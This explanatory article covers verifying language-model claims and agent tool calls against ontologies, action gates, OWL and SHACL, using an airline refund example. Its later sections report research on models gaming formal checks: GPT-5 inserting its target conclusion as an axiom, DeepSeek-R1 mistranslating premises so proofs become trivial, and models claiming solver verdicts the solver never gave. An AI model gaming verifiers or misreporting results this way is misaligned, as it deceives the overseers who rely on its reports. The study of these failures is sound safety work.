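# Checking language models' claims against formal ontologies before agents act: what it guarantees and what it does not

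## What does it mean to check a language model's claims against an ontology?

Checking a language model's claims against an ontology means translating the claims into a formal vocabulary, then running a logic program that tests them against the ontology's axioms. A language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to continue text. An ontology is a machine-readable set of axioms about which kinds of things exist in a domain and how they may relate to one another. Biomedical terminologies took this form long before there were language models to check. The newer idea is to use ontologies to check what a model writes and, above all, what an agent does. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can call to act, such as a booking database or a payment system.

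The method is appealing because a logic program always derives only what follows from its input, while nothing in how a language model works guarantees that a given sentence is true. But the logic program's input now comes from a language model, and its axioms come from people who wrote them with a limited set of cases in mind. The main question about the method is therefore how much of the logical guarantee still applies to an actual booking or payment.

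### Why fluent text can be wrong

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace such answers to training. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a false date looks much like a true one. They expect a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for that response, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

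Newer models do better. The most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, is Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to guess. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have brought that rate down to 4%. So models can learn to avoid guessing, but even the most accurate one fails to answer about a fifth of these questions correctly.

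A person reads a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's error goes straight into a database without anyone reading it first. Even chatbot errors can be costly. *Courts to Companies* (2026), a PYMNTS trade-press article, reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it even if the airline's policy forbids this. The policy is in a document that the model is told to follow. With a small, cheap model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The agent may then report the task complete, and an operator who reads the transcript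 sees nothing wrong.

### Axioms, facts and what follows from them

An axiom is a general statement that the logic program takes as given. A fact is a statement about particular things. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives an example with two axioms, that whatever has a birth date is a person and that no city is a person. Add the fact that Dublin is a city, and suppose a model tries to look up Dublin's date of birth. If Dublin had one, it would be a person by the first axiom, but the second axiom rules that out because Dublin is a city. A program can detect this contradiction from these statements alone, without any other information about Dublin or birth.

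The program that does this, called a reasoner, can test statements for consistency and conclusions for entailment. Statements are *consistent* if there is a possible situation in which they are all true. A conclusion is *entailed* if it is true in every situation in which the axioms and facts are true. With O for the axioms, F for the facts and c for a claim, logicians write entailment as O ∪ F ⊨ c. The claim c is entailed exactly when adding "not c" to O and F produces an inconsistency, and many reasoners prove conclusions this way.

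Consistency is easy to confuse with entailment, and the difference is large for an agent. Consistency is a weak property. If an ontology states only that Dublin is a city, the claims that Dublin has nine million inhabitants and that it has nine are each consistent with the ontology, but neither is entailed by it. A checker that tests for consistency accepts either claim, while one that requires entailment accepts neither until someone adds a fact about the population.

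### A refund request, step by step

Suppose an airline runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes, "The airline cancelled booking K7. Please refund me." The airline's staff have written the following in advance.

| | In words | In formal notation |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | *cancelledBy* links a booking to a party | cancelledBy(x, y) → Booking(x) ∧ Party(y) |
| Axiom | Airlines and passengers are parties | Airline(x) → Party(x); Passenger(x) → Party(x) |
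| Axiom | No party is both an airline and a passenger | ¬(Airline(x) ∧ Passenger(x)) |
| Axiom | At most one party cancels a given booking | cancelledBy(x, y) ∧ cancelledBy(x, z) → y = z |
| Rule | A booking that an airline cancelled is refundable | cancelledBy(x, y) ∧ Airline(y) → Refundable(x) |
| Rule | The agent may pay out a refundable booking that nobody has repaid yet | Refundable(x) ∧ ¬Repaid(x) → MayPayOut(x) |

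(The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not".)

The message is the *text*. In the *extraction* step a language model reads it and writes facts in the ontology's vocabulary:

- Booking(K7)
- Airline(a1)
- cancelledBy(K7, a1)

The model introduces the label a1 for "the airline". "Please refund me" yields no fact, because a request is neither true nor false. The model turns it into a proposed tool call to pay out K7. This step is neural, and the model can misread the message.

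The *check* is symbolic, so the same input always gives the same result. The reasoner first tests whether the three facts are consistent with the axioms. They are, because every axiom in the table is true in a situation where a1 is an airline, a1 cancelled K7 and nobody else did. Then the program applies the rules. An airline cancelled K7, so K7 is refundable. The last rule depends on earlier repayments, which the message doesn't mention, so the program looks in the airline's payment records. It finds no repayment for K7 and treats the records as complete. The *verdict* is that the facts are consistent and that the agent may pay. The *action*, a bank transfer, then goes through ordinary payment software.

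If the customer had cancelled K7 and lied about it, every step after the extraction, including the verdict, would be the same, because the check takes the extracted facts as given.

*Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version of this pipeline that checks answers instead of actions. The model gives an answer, a "formulizer" turns it into a formula, and a reasoner tests whether the formula is consistent with the ontology. If it is not, the program translates the conflict into English and sends it to the model as a new prompt.

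In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025) built a prototype with a toy ontology of engines. It flagged the statement that a battery causes an oil engine to fail and accepted the statement that a piston does. They report only four such test statements and simulated the model's corrected replies by hand, so the prototype shows little more than that the parts fit together.

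A check can return "unknown" as well as yes or no. The checks that Orzechowski and colleagues tested do this when the evidence needed to decide is missing, and they let the answer through without a flag. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which an ontology verifies what an LLM proposes, also keeps unknown separate from false. Its agent diagnoses faults in a simulated factory. A missing sensor reading alone does not block the agent's actions, but a repair that depends on a diagnosis has to wait until observations have confirmed it. For refunds, paying only when the permission is entailed seems the clear cautious choice. In other settings, an agent that stopped at every gap in its information would get nothing done, and logic does not determine which policy is right.

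### Where the method comes from

The symbolic half is much older. Description logics, named in the 1980s, are formal languages for describing kinds of things and their relations. Many are less expressive than first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", so that a program can always finish and return an answer. They underlie OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium published as a standard in 2004 and revised in 2009. Translating ordinary sentences into formulas remained the hard part, and in 2023 several groups used language models to do it. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a model rewrote logic problems as facts, rules and a query for a solver (the fact that Peter is 31 becomes Age(Peter, 31)). In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote constraints for a theorem prover, which could also report that the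 constraints had no solution, or more than one. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the model translated problems into first-order logic and a prover returned true, false or uncertain. With GPT-4 as translator, LINC reached 98.3% on computer-generated problems made of fairly short sentences, but on problems written by experts it did no better than GPT-4 reasoning in plain English (72.5% against 75.3%, not a statistically significant difference). Ye and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only "with respect to the parsed specification", meaning if the translation is right. Most of the premises in these problems come with the question, whereas an ontology check also relies on axioms that somebody wrote beforehand about a whole domain, and those can be wrong too.

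### Context, check or gate

Engineers use ontologies with agents in three ways, and good results in one of them are not evidence for the others.

When an ontology is used **as prompt context**, its axioms go into the model's prompt as text. The refund agent would read, before answering, that a booking is refundable if the airline cancels it. It may still get the case wrong, because no program checks what it does with that information. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, call this input-side coupling and think it is what current business systems mostly do. Their platform puts ontologies into prompts, filters the available tools by domain and requires human approval for sensitive operations, but it does not yet check the model's output against the same definitions. Their experiment of 1,800 runs therefore tested the effect of ontologies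 in prompts, and it found that agents with an ontology were better at using the right business metrics and keeping to their role.

A stricter use of an ontology is to restrict what the model can write. In *The Semantic Training Gap (2026)*, a model called industrial tools that take a station's identifier as input. When it could enter free text, 31 of 72 calls contained an identifier that did not exist, such as "BOND-1" for a bonding station. When the tools accepted only identifiers listed in the ontology, none did. But the list also gave the model the correct names, so part of the gain must come from that information rather than the constraint.

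**As a check on answers.** The model answers first, and a program then tests the answer, or the database query behind it, against the axioms. If the program flags a problem, the model usually tries again. A false alarm may lead the agent to change a correct answer, so an evaluation has to count the correct answers a check flags as well as the wrong ones it catches. Putting the ontology in the model's prompt can also make the check less effective. In an exploratory comparison on the protein database UniProt, Orzechowski and colleagues tested a check built from the database's published ontology. The share of wrong answers it caught was 14 percentage points lower when the model had that ontology in its prompt than when it had one derived from the data. A plausible explanation is that a model that has seen the axioms makes fewer of the mistakes they can expose, so more of its remaining mistakes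 are of other kinds.

**A gate on actions** is a deterministic check that allows or blocks a proposed tool call before it runs. Reddy and colleagues define it as a function of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, with "allow" or "reject" as its only outputs. It doesn't call a language model or change any data. If the gate rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can plan again. The refund agent's gate would check only the call that pays out K7, not the wording of the agent's reply to the customer. Tests of a gate should measure how many forbidden actions it stops, how many legitimate ones it stops, and whether the agent still finishes its task.

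Much of the evidence on gates concerns explicit rules in general, and only some of it concerns ontologies in the strict sense. Reddy and colleagues tested gates written as short Python functions. *NOMOS (2026)* compiles written policies into gates, and *LEANGUARD (2026)* defines its rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean policies for retail, airline and telecom agents contain 45 rules over 43 tools. An automated step drafted the definitions from the policy text, and people reviewed and corrected them before the experiment began. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a program can enforce when a tool is called.

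## How does text become statements a reasoner can check?

Extraction in the refund example involves several choices, and the language model can get any of them wrong. For example, a slightly longer message might read, "The airline cancelled booking K7 on 3 May and it still hasn't paid me back. Please refund me."

### From a message to facts

The model first splits the message into single claims, here that the airline cancelled K7 on 3 May and that it has not repaid the customer. Some sentences make several claims with one verb. *Text2KGBench-LettrIA* (Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for annotating test sentences by hand. Under these rules, a sentence saying that two people designed something becomes two facts, one for each designer.

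Then the model chooses classes and relations from the ontology. "Cancelled", "called off" and "scrapped" should all become *cancelledBy*. The refund ontology has few classes and relations to choose from, but the one used in *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Ilves, Barbu and Übi, 2026) has six entity types and 96 relation types. Sometimes the ontology has no suitable term. The refund ontology has no relation for dates, so "on 3 May" is lost, which matters if the airline's policy sets a deadline for claims. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) reports that its initial ontology had to be refined because domain experts found it could not express everything they needed without ambiguity.

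The model also has to link names and pronouns to individuals. "K7" should point to a record in the booking database and "it" to the airline. If one company sold the ticket and another flew the plane, "the airline" could refer to either. Plu and colleagues resolve an ambiguous "which" to the noun phrase just before it. This rule always gives an answer, but the answer is sometimes wrong.

The model can then write the facts down, in many systems as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (K7, *cancelledBy*, a1). A plain triple can't express "not", so "hasn't paid me back" needs a formula, ¬Repaid(K7). General statements, such as the refund rules, need formulas with variables.

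A careful system records which words in the source support each fact. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (Lin, 2026) extracts relations between characters from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Its prompt lists the ontology's relation types and tells the model to give, for every triple, the supporting passage and the chapter in which the relation holds. If a triple breaks a rule, such as one about kinship, the program sends it back to the model for repair. The recorded passage saves a human reviewer a lot of searching. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the text, but it is harder to confirm that they support the fact.

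Translating text into logic correctly requires knowing what each symbol means. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) treats an ontology as a vocabulary, a labelling that gives each symbol's meaning in ordinary language, and a set of axioms, called the theory. The name *cancelledBy* hints at a meaning to people and language models, but a reasoner would reach the same conclusions if cancelledBy(K7, a1) were renamed R(c1, c2) throughout. If the labelling leaves open whether moving a flight by eight hours counts as cancelling it, two careful translators may disagree, and logic alone cannot determine which translation is right.

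Brunello and colleagues distinguish choosing a vocabulary from translating text into it. "Every student passed some exam" can become a statement about students and exams, a statement about grades, or a single property of students, PassedSomeExam. All three are reasonable, but the last leaves no way to query which exam a student passed. An agent that works with a fixed ontology only has to translate, and models seem to be good at this. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tests the two tasks separately and reports strong scores even for GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, two small older models.

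### What a schema enforces

Developers can force a model's output into a fixed format, for example through constrained decoding. As the model writes, software allows only tokens (words or pieces of words) that continue a grammatically valid formula. The output then always parses, and if the grammar lists the permitted relations, the model can't use any others. For the refund agent, a schema could guarantee that *cancelledBy* always connects an existing booking to a known party.

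It could not guarantee that this is the right party. If p1 is the customer, cancelledBy(K7, a1) and cancelledBy(K7, p1) both fit the schema, and only the message shows which is correct. Putting the vocabulary in the model's prompt has a similar limit. In a pilot study with GPT-4o-mini, Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades (2026, *OG-NSD*) found that doing so brought the output closer to the ontology's terms but did not necessarily make it more precise.

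Benchmarks score conformity to the ontology separately from support in the source. In *Text2KGBench*, Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) gave models a sentence and an ontology and asked for triples that complied with the ontology and were faithful to the sentence. According to *AutoOntic* (2026), their conformance score measures only whether a triple's relation belongs to the ontology's vocabulary, so a triple in which a city cancels a birthday would pass if "cancels" is in that vocabulary.

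*Text2KGBench-LettrIA* is a stricter successor to part of that benchmark. Plu and colleagues rebuilt 19 ontologies and re-annotated 4,860 sentences, which gave 14,882 triples. The annotators could use only what a sentence states. If a sentence says that a company "was founded in Paris", they could label Paris a place but not a city, because the sentence doesn't say it is a city, even though that is true.

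The new scores include whether each relation connects the types of things the ontology allows. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correctly formatted output 99.8% of the time, and about 99% of its relations met these type constraints, but its F1 score for relations was 0.71. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. A version of the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2 that the team had trained on this task scored 0.83, although 96% of its relations met the type constraints. Choosing between these two models by conformity would therefore mean choosing the one that extracts relations less accurately.

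These models date from 2025, but later work still needs both measurements. Tiwari and Lopes Oliveira (2026) report conformance above 0.90 in most domains of one part of *Text2KGBench* and hallucination rates below 0.20 in most domains, so a good deal of the content could still be unsupported. *Better Later Than Sooner* (Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio, 2026) corrects triples against the ontology after extraction. It measures consistency with the ontology directly and uses question answering to test how much of the text's meaning has survived.

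### How translations go wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into the types below. The types that cover single statements, from wrong connective to wrong argument order, come from earlier research, including an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students. The paper adds the remaining types because a model that translates a whole set of premises can also invent some, lose some or make them contradict each other. The examples use the refund vocabulary, with ∀ meaning "for every" and ∃ meaning "there is at least one".

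| Error | Correct | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | Airline(x) → Party(x) | Airline(x) ∧ Party(x) |
| Wrong negation | ¬Repaid(K7) | Repaid(K7) |
| Wrong quantifier | ∀x (Booking(x) → Refundable(x)) | ∃x (Booking(x) ∧ Refundable(x)) |
| Wrong direction | Repaid(x) → Refundable(x) | Refundable(x) → Repaid(x) |
| Wrong scope | ¬(Refundable(K7) ∧ Repaid(K7)) | ¬Refundable(K7) ∧ Repaid(K7) |
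| Wrong predicate | Refundable(K7) | Repaid(K7) |
| Wrong entity | cancelledBy(K7, a1) | cancelledBy(K8, a1) |
| Wrong argument order | cancelledBy(K7, a1) | cancelledBy(a1, K7) |
| Fabricated axiom | (nothing in the text) | Booking(x) → Refundable(x) |
| Conclusion as axiom | (the rules have to derive this) | MayPayOut(K7) |
| Omitted premise | Repaid(K7) | (nothing) |
| Dropped condition | cancelledBy(x, y) ∧ Airline(y) → Refundable(x) | cancelledBy(x, y) → Refundable(x) |
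| Induced contradiction | Repaid(K7) | Repaid(K7) and ¬Repaid(K7) |

A small error in translating text into logic can change its meaning. The wrong connective, for example, turns "every airline is a party" into "everything is an airline and a party". An error that introduces a contradiction is worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A program that checked only whether permission to pay follows from the facts, without first checking that the facts are consistent, would then approve any payment.

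Whether a reasoner detects an error depends on the axioms. Suppose the model gives the customer and the airline the same label and writes both Passenger(a1) and Airline(a1). The reasoner reports a contradiction, because the airline's staff have written an axiom that no party is both a passenger and an airline. Now suppose the customer writes, "I cancelled booking K7 because the airline had moved the flight", and the model extracts cancelledBy(K7, a1), where a1 is the airline. This is false but consistent with every axiom. The rules make K7 refundable, and the agent pays the refund if nobody has paid it yet. The reasoner does not receive the customer's message, so it cannot check the extracted fact against it.

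A reasoner can miss swapped arguments. From cancelledBy(a1, K7), it infers that the airline is a booking and that K7 is a party. A person would reject this at once, but none of the axioms in the refund example rules it out. The reasoner would find a contradiction only if the staff had also written that no booking is a party.

### Valid proofs from unfaithful premises

Kim and colleagues tested how often GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 get such errors past a proof checker. They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO (a set written by experts) and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate the premises and the conclusion into Lean and then prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks the proof but takes the axioms as given, so a model could pass the check by writing axioms that make the proof easy. They call this formalization gaming, meaning an unfaithful translation that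 allows a proof a faithful translation would not have allowed. The definition depends only on the outcome, so applying it doesn't require guessing the model's intentions.

In the single-pass set-up, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. To provoke gaming, the researchers told the model which answer to prove, ran each problem in both directions, and in one condition hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled in Lean, but there was little sign of gaming. Models free to choose their answer said "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and when they committed to true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Models told to prove something false mostly reported failure.

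A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from these runs and rated the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful premises should not give a wrong answer, so either the judge was too lenient or the benchmark was wrong. Eight FOLIO problems did turn out to have contradictory premises or a wrong label. The hint seems to have had some effect, since the judge rated the translation unfaithful in 17 of 49 wrong answers with it and 12 of 75 without it.

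An obvious safeguard is to have the model write the axioms and the theorem in one call, then prove the theorem in a later call without changing them. When GPT-5 was tested this way, it still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (three per problem). Of the 105 cases analysed, 59 added the conclusion that GPT-5 was supposed to prove, 17 added common knowledge that the premises did not mention, 13 added something invented, and 12 added an axiom that made the set contradictory. The additions tended to come after failed attempts to prove the theorem from the original axioms. A program can easily catch them by comparing the two calls' versions line by line. An agent's developers can avoid the problem altogether by storing the axioms where the model can't edit them.

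DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two cases. Its errors were already in the translation, so comparing stages can't find them. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the premise and conclusion the same formula and the proof trivial. Its written reasoning even includes a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. In a single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and used that to prove a false answer.

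The judge model missed both of these mistranslations. When the authors checked a sample of 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found that it had overlooked an error in six. So there is no reliable count of DeepSeek-R1's silent mistranslations, and the contrast between the two models rests partly on individual cases. The set-up may also have encouraged fabrication, because a model in the second stage could not correct a bad translation from the first.

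### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Contracts leave more for the reader to infer than logic problems do. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits* using ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs clauses from real non-disclosure agreements with hypotheses about them. They relabelled 400 examples by strict logical entailment, which changed 71 from "entailment" to "neutral". One clause, for example, allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because nothing in the clause says that the agreement states the purpose. Adding reworded hypotheses brought the dataset to 610 examples.

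Five models answered each question directly. They also translated the clause and hypothesis into first-order logic. Each model then judged its own formulas, and so did Z3, an SMT solver, which is a kind of reasoner that tests formulas for consistency. The table gives the share of correct answers. Always choosing the most common label would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
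|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

For every model, Z3 did worse than the model did on the same formulas, although Z3 makes no errors of logic. One reason is that even after three rounds of repair, the code for Z3 was unusable in up to 28.7% of cases (Llama), though Claude had no such failures. Another is that the formulas often lacked an assumption connecting the clause to the hypothesis, and without it Z3 correctly returns "neutral". Some formulas instead assumed too much. From a clause about returning materials on request, a model produced axioms about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract, none of which the clause mentions. The prompt had asked for implicit assumptions, which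 invites a model to supply too many. People also find it hard to judge how much to assume, and two annotators with the same guidelines agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The prompt told the models to classify each case by running the solver, but they often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" where Z3, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". This explains their better scores. Wang and colleagues call it scope laundering because it presents informal reasoning as a formal result. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding cases where Qwen's code was invalid). An agent's reasoner therefore has to run as a separate program, and the verdict has to come directly from that program rather than from the model's account of it.

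### Newer models

The newest models translate much better than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample, this criterion matched the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

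An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages, compiled 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the criterion. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejections were mistranslations. A model can clear a compiler error by changing what the statement means. Error messages raised the compilation rate by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the criterion.

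One of the mistranslations follows its source almost word for word. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. But Lean's library defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. This makes the Lean version false. The translator has to know how the library defines "inverse", much as the refund agent has to know what the airline counts as a cancellation.

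GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better in a single attempt without tools. They compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each, compared with about 21% from its own single attempts. Most of the 54 rejected translations were probably fine, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and classed only four as translation errors. But Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate could be higher. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. The refund agent also has to read customers' emails, which are less exact than textbooks.

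### Checking the translation itself

As models improve, a judge model's own mistakes become a larger share of the errors it reports. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-built grammar of English instead of a judge model. Their program derives the possible readings of a sentence from the grammar and writes each one as a formula. Z3 then tests whether the language model's translation is logically equivalent to any of them. A sentence often has several legitimate readings. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections of English-to-logic translations allow more than one reading.

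Clark and Katz tested their program on 2,000 long sentences paired with translations, half of which contained a single error such as a reversed implication or a changed quantifier. The program sorted all 2,000 correctly. They also tested three small language models as judges. The best, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but caught only 49.9% of the wrong ones. Larger models might do better, but they did not test any.

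The program makes mistakes of its own. It accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", a reading that the grammar allows but that speakers rarely intend. It also abstains when it can't analyse a sentence. On three sets of reasoning problems, a reasoner answered only if the program had certified every premise and the question. Every answer was correct, but the reasoner answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. Those problems consist of simple, regular sentences, and the program was set up separately for each kind of problem. It would probably abstain much more often on customers' emails.

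## What can type constraints and consistency checks detect?

Once a model has written a claim in the ontology's vocabulary, a reasoner can test it against type constraints, which are axioms about which kinds of things a relation may connect and which kinds exclude each other. Ontologies usually combine these with limits on how many values a relation may have. The last two examples in the table are additions an airline might make to the refund ontology.

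| Constraint | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | R(x, y) → C(x) | Whatever a party cancels is a booking: cancelledBy(x, y) → Booking(x) |
| Range | R(x, y) → D(y) | Whoever cancels a booking is a party: cancelledBy(x, y) → Party(y) |
| Disjointness | ¬(C(x) ∧ D(x)) | Nothing is both an airline and a passenger: ¬(Airline(x) ∧ Passenger(x)) |
| Functional property | R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z) → y = z | At most one party cancels a given booking: cancelledBy(x, y) ∧ cancelledBy(x, z) → y = z |
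| Cardinality | C(x) → R(x, y) holds for at least m and at most n different y | A booking has between one and nine passengers |
| Datatype | R(x, v) → v is a value of type T | A refund amount is a decimal number |

### How a reasoner finds a clash

Suppose the airline's booking system has a record that the customer, p1, cancelled K7 online. The customer's message blames the airline, so the language model extracts cancelledBy(K7, a1). If the check loads the booking record as well as the extracted facts, the reasoner can derive a contradiction:

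1. The facts include cancelledBy(K7, a1) and cancelledBy(K7, p1).
2. At most one party cancels a given booking, so a1 and p1 are the same party.
3. p1 is a passenger, so a1 is a passenger too.
4. a1 is an airline, and nothing is both an airline and a passenger.

When the check used only the message, a customer who lied about the cancellation got the refund. Here the same lie does not get the customer a refund, because the airline's record contradicts it. But the contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false. The record could be wrong, for instance if an employee cancelled K7 from the customer's account.

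In the second step, the reasoner treats a1 and p1 as two names for the same party, because OWL allows one thing to have several names, as "BA" and "British Airways" name one company. This surprises many people, who would expect two different cancellers to be an error already, but the contradiction arises only from the disjointness axiom. If the data named two airlines as cancellers of K7, the reasoner would merge them without warning unless another axiom stated that they are different companies.

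Domain, range, subclass and functional axioms can never produce a contradiction on their own, as long as the facts contain no "not". To see why, imagine a situation that contains a single thing. Every name refers to it, it belongs to every class, and every relation connects it to itself. All the facts are true in this situation, and so are all the axioms of these four types. The situation is absurd, but consistency requires only that some possible situation makes everything true. (Numbers, dates and text are an exception, because OWL fixes in advance what they are. The text "two hundred" is not a decimal number in any situation, so a datatype axiom can produce a clash by itself.)

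A consistency check will accept almost anything a model writes if the ontology has no disjointness axioms or other axioms that rule something out. Twenty classes form 190 pairs, and authors easily forget to declare some of the disjoint ones. OWL lets them declare a whole list of classes mutually disjoint in one axiom, but they still have to remember to add it.

### Why a storm can become a party

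Suppose a customer writes, "A storm cancelled my flight", and the model extracts Storm(s1) and cancelledBy(K7, s1). The reasoner infers that the storm is a party, just as it inferred from swapped arguments that the airline was a booking. It does this because the range axiom is an if-then statement. If something is cancelled by s1, then s1 is a party. Newcomers to OWL usually expect the axiom to reject the storm, as a database or a programming language would.

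This follows from OWL's open-world assumption, which treats whatever the ontology and the facts leave out as unknown rather than false. Nobody has listed the storm as a party, but that doesn't rule out its being one. The same inference is useful when the data are incomplete. If a message says that SkyJet cancelled K7 and the ontology has no entry for SkyJet, the reasoner correctly infers that SkyJet is a party and can continue.

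To make the reasoner reject the claim about the storm, the airline's staff can add an axiom that no storm is a party. They would then need similar axioms for strikes, computer failures and volcanic ash, or one class for all such events that is disjoint from parties. The reasoner also needs a statement that s1 is a storm. If the model extracts only cancelledBy(K7, s1), the reasoner finds no contradiction.

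For a similar reason, an OWL consistency check does not report that a required value is missing from the data. Given the axiom that every booking has at least one passenger, a reasoner infers that booking K7 has an unidentified passenger, even if the data name none.

### Treating gaps as errors

Databases usually use a closed-world reading instead, in which whatever the data do not contain counts as false or missing. In 2009, Motik, Horrocks and Sattler proposed letting an ontology's author mark some axioms as integrity constraints, which the data must satisfy, while the other axioms continue to produce inferences. If the range of *cancelledBy* were such a constraint, K7's canceller would have to be a party according to the data and the ordinary axioms. The constraint itself could not supply the missing type, so the storm would fail the check.

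The more common tool today is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which the W3C published as a standard in 2017. A successor, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), was still a working draft in August 2026. A SHACL "shape" selects some things in the data, such as all bookings, and lists conditions for them. Conditions can require a relation's values to have a certain class or datatype, set a minimum or maximum number of values, or require text to match a pattern. The validator reports each thing that fails and the type of condition it breaks, usually with the relation and the offending value.

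In the W3C's introductory example, a shape requires that people work only for companies. Calvin works for UntypedCompany. The validator flags this because the data contain no statement that UntypedCompany is a company. An OWL reasoner given the corresponding range axiom would instead infer that it is one.

The table compares the two approaches on K7. It assumes that the refund ontology has the extra axioms from the first table but none about storms, and that the SHACL shapes state the same conditions.

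| Data about K7 | OWL consistency check | SHACL validation |
|---|---|---|
| A storm cancelled it | Infers that the storm is a party | Violation |
| SkyJet, whose type nobody recorded, cancelled it | Infers that SkyJet is a party | Violation |
| No passenger on record | Infers an unnamed passenger | Violation |
| Two airlines cancelled it | Infers that they are the same airline | Violation |
| An airline and a passenger cancelled it | Contradiction | Violation |
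| The refund amount is the text "two hundred" | Contradiction | Violation |

OWL misses the storm, while SHACL catches it but raises a false alarm about SkyJet. In the fourth row, OWL has missed an error if a1 and a2 are two companies, and SHACL has flagged a correct record if they are two spellings of one company's name. In general, the open-world reading misses errors wherever the ontology's author forgot to rule something out, and the closed-world reading produces false alarms wherever the data are incomplete. An airline's own booking database is fairly complete, so gaps there probably indicate errors, but facts extracted from a short email are nearly always incomplete.

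Some policies need the closed-world reading. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translates a university's rules into SHACL. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes a condition that each student has at least one registration, and a ban becomes a maximum count of zero. A permission produces only an informational note, because not using it breaks no rule. An open-world check could never report that a student had failed to register, because a registration might exist outside the data.

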